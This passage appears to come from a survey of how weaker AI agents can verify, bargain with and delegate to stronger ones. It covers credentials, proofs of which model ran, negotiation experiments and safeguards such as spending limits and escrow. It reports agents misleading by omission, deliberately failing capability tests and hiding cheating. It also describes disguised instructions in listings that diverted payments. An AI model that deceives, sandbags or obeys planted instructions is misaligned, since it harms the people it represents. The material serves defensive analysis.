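A valid credential may describe an agent's abilities as they were months ago. An agent could also pass an identity check and then exaggerate its skills to attract work, a weakness the security firm Trustwave found in A2A's cards. AgentDID therefore adds challenges about the agent's current condition, such as its workload and context.

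In tests on an experimental version of the Ethereum blockchain, operations took seconds and cost less than one US dollar in fees. That delay and fee are reasonable for registering an agent or starting a long collaboration, but not for every message when an agent exchanges thousands.

Credentials could help when the capability gap is large, because an issuer can have more expertise than the scheduling agent and can spend weeks testing the strong agent. The scheduling agent then relies on the issuer being competent and honest, which AgentDID's security analysis assumes.

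### Testing whether the other party is an agent

A credential shows that someone holds a key, but that someone could be a person or a simple script. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACAPTCHA*, reverse the familiar test that asks website visitors to prove they are human. Their test looks for three abilities: taking actions, reasoning about ordinary language, and remembering information from one step to the next. A script with fixed rules cannot reason about new instructions. A program that merely forwards text to a language model cannot act. People can do all three, but not quickly enough. The verifier therefore sets a time limit τ such that

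*T*(AI) ≪ τ ≪ *T*(human),

where *T* is the time each needs to complete the test.

The verifier generates a random scenario and describes it in ordinary language. The other party must then visit a series of web addresses in the right order, using what it learned from the earlier ones. The verifier wrote the puzzle, so it can check the answer without solving it, much as the verifier in the graph protocol knows which graph it shuffled.

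The evaluation was preliminary and used a simulation instead of human participants. A person could also get around the test by having an agent take it for them. The more important limitation for the scheduling agent is that passing shows only a minimum level of ability. A much stronger agent can pass without revealing how much more it can do, or fail on purpose, so the test cannot measure the size of the capability gap.

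### Proving which model ran

A company might promise to answer the university with its strongest model but secretly use a cheaper one. Identity credentials would not reveal this, because the company could use the same key with either model.

One solution is a cryptographic proof of the computation. The company first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. With each answer, it proves that running a model with these weights on the given input produces that answer. Running a model is an exactly defined computation, so the methods behind doubly efficient proofs can apply, and a zero-knowledge version could keep the weights secret. The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof, which has to account for every multiplication the model performs. A model with ten billion weights typically performs about ten billion multiplications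 for each short piece of text.

If the university has a copy of the weights, it can use a check that needs less computation. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, and Freivalds' test can check the products. When the model processes 1,000 pieces of text together, testing a large product once takes roughly a thousandth of the work of computing it. But the company must also send the intermediate results, and the verifier must read every weight, which may be too much for a small agent. Chips also round numbers slightly differently, so the test must tolerate small differences without letting a different model pass.

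Hardware attestation requires far less computation. A chip with a secret key from its manufacturer signs a fingerprint of the software and weights it has loaded. The scheduling agent only has to check this signature and compare the fingerprint with the one the company published. It must trust the manufacturer and assume that the company, which physically holds the chip, has not extracted the key.

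Under either method, the proof must also cover the full input. If it covers only the model and the answer, the company could add a hidden instruction to recommend its own exam software. The university would then receive the right model's answer to a different input from the one it sent.

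## Bargaining and delegation between unequal agents

Even if the scheduling agent can check every statement a supplier's agent makes, it can still agree to a bad deal, because a stronger agent can choose which true statements to make and may also be better at bargaining or persuasion.

### A bad deal built on true statements

The university wants a one-year licence for exam software. It would pay up to $12,000, and serving it would cost the supplier $4,000, so any price in between benefits both. The supplier's agent, which is much stronger than the scheduling agent, sends three claims with signed evidence:

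- The list price is $13,000.
- Three universities of similar size paid $11,000 each last year.
- The supplier is offering the licence for $10,500 and will withdraw the offer on Friday.

The scheduling agent verifies all three and accepts. Of the $8,000 gained from the trade, the supplier gets $6,500 and the university $1,500. The supplier's agent did not mention that eleven other universities of similar size had paid $7,000 each. The average across all 14 was about $7,857, which is $2,643 less than this university paid. The deadline was real, but only because the supplier had set it.

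Every claim was true, so more checking would not have helped. The scheduling agent needed to ask for a different claim, such as that no similar university had paid less than $10,500. The supplier's agent could not truthfully have said this, and if it had declined to answer, the scheduling agent could have assumed the worst. Assuming the worst from silence takes little skill, but the agent has to know what to ask. It may also lose a favorable deal when a supplier has an innocent reason for silence, such as a confidentiality agreement.

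Tests for lying can overlook omissions. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) instructs its automatic judge to count an invented fee as a false claim, but not a failure to mention what a company owes its customer. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes training agents to decide what to disclose in the interest of the person they represent. At most 3.1% of the 500 replies sampled from each model contained false or misleading statements, and training barely changed the rate. The other side can therefore infer little about what an agent has left out from a low rate of false statements.

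Sellers also have a reason to leave things out. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) found that more honest sales agents got worse sales scores in simulated conversations.

An agent that knows more does not always get the better deal. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had two copies of the same model bargain over groceries. One copy knew both sides' limit prices, while the other knew only its own and a range for its opponent's. On an honesty scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true, the informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. Yet the uninformed side got between 58% and 70% of the gains, because it made ambitious offers and the informed side conceded. Training agents for profit got them better deals but made them less honest, so the results for untrained models may understate the risk.

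### Experiments with stronger and weaker agents

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured what a weaker agent costs its user. Their agents bargained for up to 30 rounds over real cars, electronics and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and compared it with three weaker models. The table gives the results for the weakest and the strongest of those three:

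| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

Having a weak agent cost sellers more than it cost buyers. The last column shows revenue, so the sellers' profits fell by an even larger percentage. The comparison covers only 39 negotiations that every pair completed, and all the models are now old.

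In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their real belongings. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then traded in four parallel markets without asking anyone for approval. In two markets, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

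For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their loss. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's deals 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could be chance. The survey may have been too small to detect a modest difference in satisfaction. But participants saw their results from all four markets, whereas an ordinary user would see one price and have nothing to compare it with.

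A model's general ability is an imperfect guide to how good a deal it will get. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from three companies. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gains and a weaker GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2%. But Alibaba's most capable Qwen model got only 27% when it sold to other companies' best models.

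Ability was a better guide to serious mistakes. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

Weaker agents can also be easier to manipulate. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which some businesses added fake awards, fake reviews or disguised instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but the disguised instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all payments to the manipulative business. Checking credentials would expose the fake awards, but it would not protect a buyer from pressure based on a true statement, such as the Friday deadline.

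### Safeguards that don't require understanding the other side

The university can limit its losses even if its agent doesn't understand the supplier's tactics.

A spending limit prevents very large losses if the payment service enforces it. The budget in Zhu and colleagues' experiments was only an instruction, and Qwen2.5-7B exceeded it in about 12% of cases. If the service had refused payments above $9,000, the scheduling agent could not have paid $10,500. The agent could still have overpaid below the limit or made several smaller payments, so the university also needs a limit on the total.

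The university should keep the limit secret and base it on what alternatives cost. Zhu and colleagues found that sellers' agents often asked for the budget early and then based their offers on it. Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget and paid more than the retail price.

Limits can also block useful trades. In one negotiation from *Who Should Know What?* (2026), the seller's cost was $35 and the buyer valued the item at $41.40, but the seller first asked for $70. A safeguard eventually blocked the trade, although any price between $35 and $41.40 would have benefited both sides. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that a contract is profitable. This would catch the loss-making contracts that weak models accept, but the $10,500 licence would pass because it still leaves the university $1,500 better off.

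Escrow reduces the risk that one side breaks its promise. A third party holds the payment and releases it when the supplier delivers. This protects the university from paying for nothing and the supplier from delivering without payment, but it doesn't prevent either side from agreeing to a bad price.

Making payment depend on verified completion also protects the university against some defective work. For example, the escrow service might release the money only after the software has scheduled last year's exams without a clash, a test the scheduling agent can run itself. However, the software could pass and still contain a hidden weakness that someone exploits later. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind list this among the threats to the framework they propose in *Intelligent AI Delegation* for delegating work to AI agents. They have not tested the framework in practice.

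They also propose that the supplier deposit a bond, which it can lose in a dispute. A bond deters cheating only if the expected loss exceeds the gain. Suppose the supplier could earn $3,000 by selling exam records and has a 20% chance of being caught. A $5,000 bond makes the expected loss only $1,000. To deter the sale, the bond would have to exceed $15,000. A stronger agent may be better at hiding what it does, which lowers the chance of catching it and raises the bond needed, but the weaker side has no good way to estimate that chance.

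Reversible steps limit the damage if problems appear early enough. The university can license the software for one month, try it in one department and keep the old system running. But it cannot recall exam records that someone has copied, and a supplier that knows about the trial can behave well until it ends. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or sending an email outside the organisation.

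A cooling-off period would let the university cancel within, say, seven days without giving a reason. The closest equivalent in *Intelligent AI Delegation* is a dispute period, in which the buyer can challenge the work by depositing a bond as large as the supplier's. The bond discourages frivolous complaints, but a small buyer may be unable to afford it.

Extra time would help because agents tend to settle too early. In Bansal and colleagues' market, every model chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in negotiations. Doubao 2.0 Pro reached agreement after 2.14 rounds on average and scored 0.55 for the gains it secured, while Claude Opus 4.6 took 4.39 rounds and scored at least 0.75.

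But waiting helps only if the agent learns something in the meantime. The scheduling agent could spend the week collecting quotes from other suppliers. It would learn more about the $10,500 price from two offers of $7,000 than from a close study of the supplier's arguments, unless the suppliers had agreed on their prices.

Finally, the agent can refer decisions beyond its ability to a person or a stronger adviser, but it may not recognise which decisions those are. It may also hesitate to question a more capable agent. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to aviation, where large differences in experience and authority can discourage junior crew from raising concerns. The university should therefore set fixed triggers for referral, such as any first purchase from a supplier or any irreversible step.

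Project Deal suggests that a person may not spot a bad deal either. Someone who receives too many requests may also start approving them without reading them. A stronger adviser reduces the gap in ability, but the university then has to trust the adviser, which could have a stake in the sale.

### Splitting a task into checkable parts

The university may want to give a stronger agent a whole job, such as organising the exam period. Tomašev and colleagues propose contract-first decomposition, in which the delegator hands over a part of the job only if they can verify its result precisely. Otherwise, they split that part further until each piece matches an available check.

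Much of the work for the exam period can be divided this way. The scheduling agent can check that the timetable has no clashes, that each room has enough seats, and that the invigilators' rota fits their availability and the budget. A request for a "fair" timetable has to be divided further. The agent can count the students who have exams on consecutive days, but it can't determine whether this is the right measure of fairness.

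The university has several options for the remaining parts. For matters of preference, the strong agent can suggest a few timetables and let a person choose. If a decision is reversible, the university can try it on a small scale. If a part is neither checkable nor reversible, such as deleting old exam records, a person should make the decision and carry it out. Tomašev and colleagues likewise reserve some parts for people, and require an agent to stop or consult a person when an important, irreversible part goes wrong.

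Splitting a job into parts can create new errors. Suppose a student has one exam that ends at 11:00 and another that starts at 11:15, in rooms on campuses 40 minutes apart. The timetable has no clash and both rooms have enough seats, but the student cannot reach the second exam on time. The scheduling agent also needs to check how the parts fit together. If the strong agent drew up the list of parts, it may have left one out, so the university should compare the list with its own records from earlier years.

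The strong agent may also pass some of the work to other agents, but under the proposed framework it remains responsible for all of the work. Long chains of delegation include what Tomašev and colleagues call liability firebreaks, points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything done further down or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority. This gives the university one party to hold responsible, but that party may be unable to pay for a large loss.

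### What the limits cost

These limits can give up much of the benefit of a stronger agent, which is most valuable where the weaker one cannot check its work. On some tasks they give up very little. The scheduling agent can accept any timetable without clashes, even if the strong agent found it by a method nobody else understands. They give up much more when the strong agent offers advice such as a plan to reorganise teaching, whose benefits might take years to appear.

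Whether the limits are worthwhile depends on the size and likelihood of a failure. Suppose the strong agent saves the university $10,000 a month when it has a free hand and $7,000 under limits. A serious failure would cost $500,000 without limits and $20,000 with them. If the chance of a failure is the same either way, the limits pay for themselves when that chance exceeds

3,000 / (500,000 − 20,000) = 1/160

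per month, or about 0.6%. The university can measure the $3,000 it gives up, but it can hardly estimate the chance of failure. An agent that failed at exactly this rate would still get through a whole year without a failure about 93% of the time.

Tomašev and colleagues say that negotiating, monitoring and verifying can cost more than a small task is worth, so they would let short, low-risk tasks skip most of the process. But they expect competition to push agents to drop expensive checks, and they worry that people with less money would have to rely on unverified work. They therefore want compulsory checks for some kinds of task, such as financial transactions.

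They would also give agents with a good reputation more freedom, which recovers some of the lost value, but they note that an agent can build its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk work. A year of honest $1,000 purchases is weak evidence of what an agent would do with $500,000. As the agent's record grows, the university can reasonably raise the agent's limit on purchases the university can cancel, but it should still require a person's approval for large steps it cannot undo.
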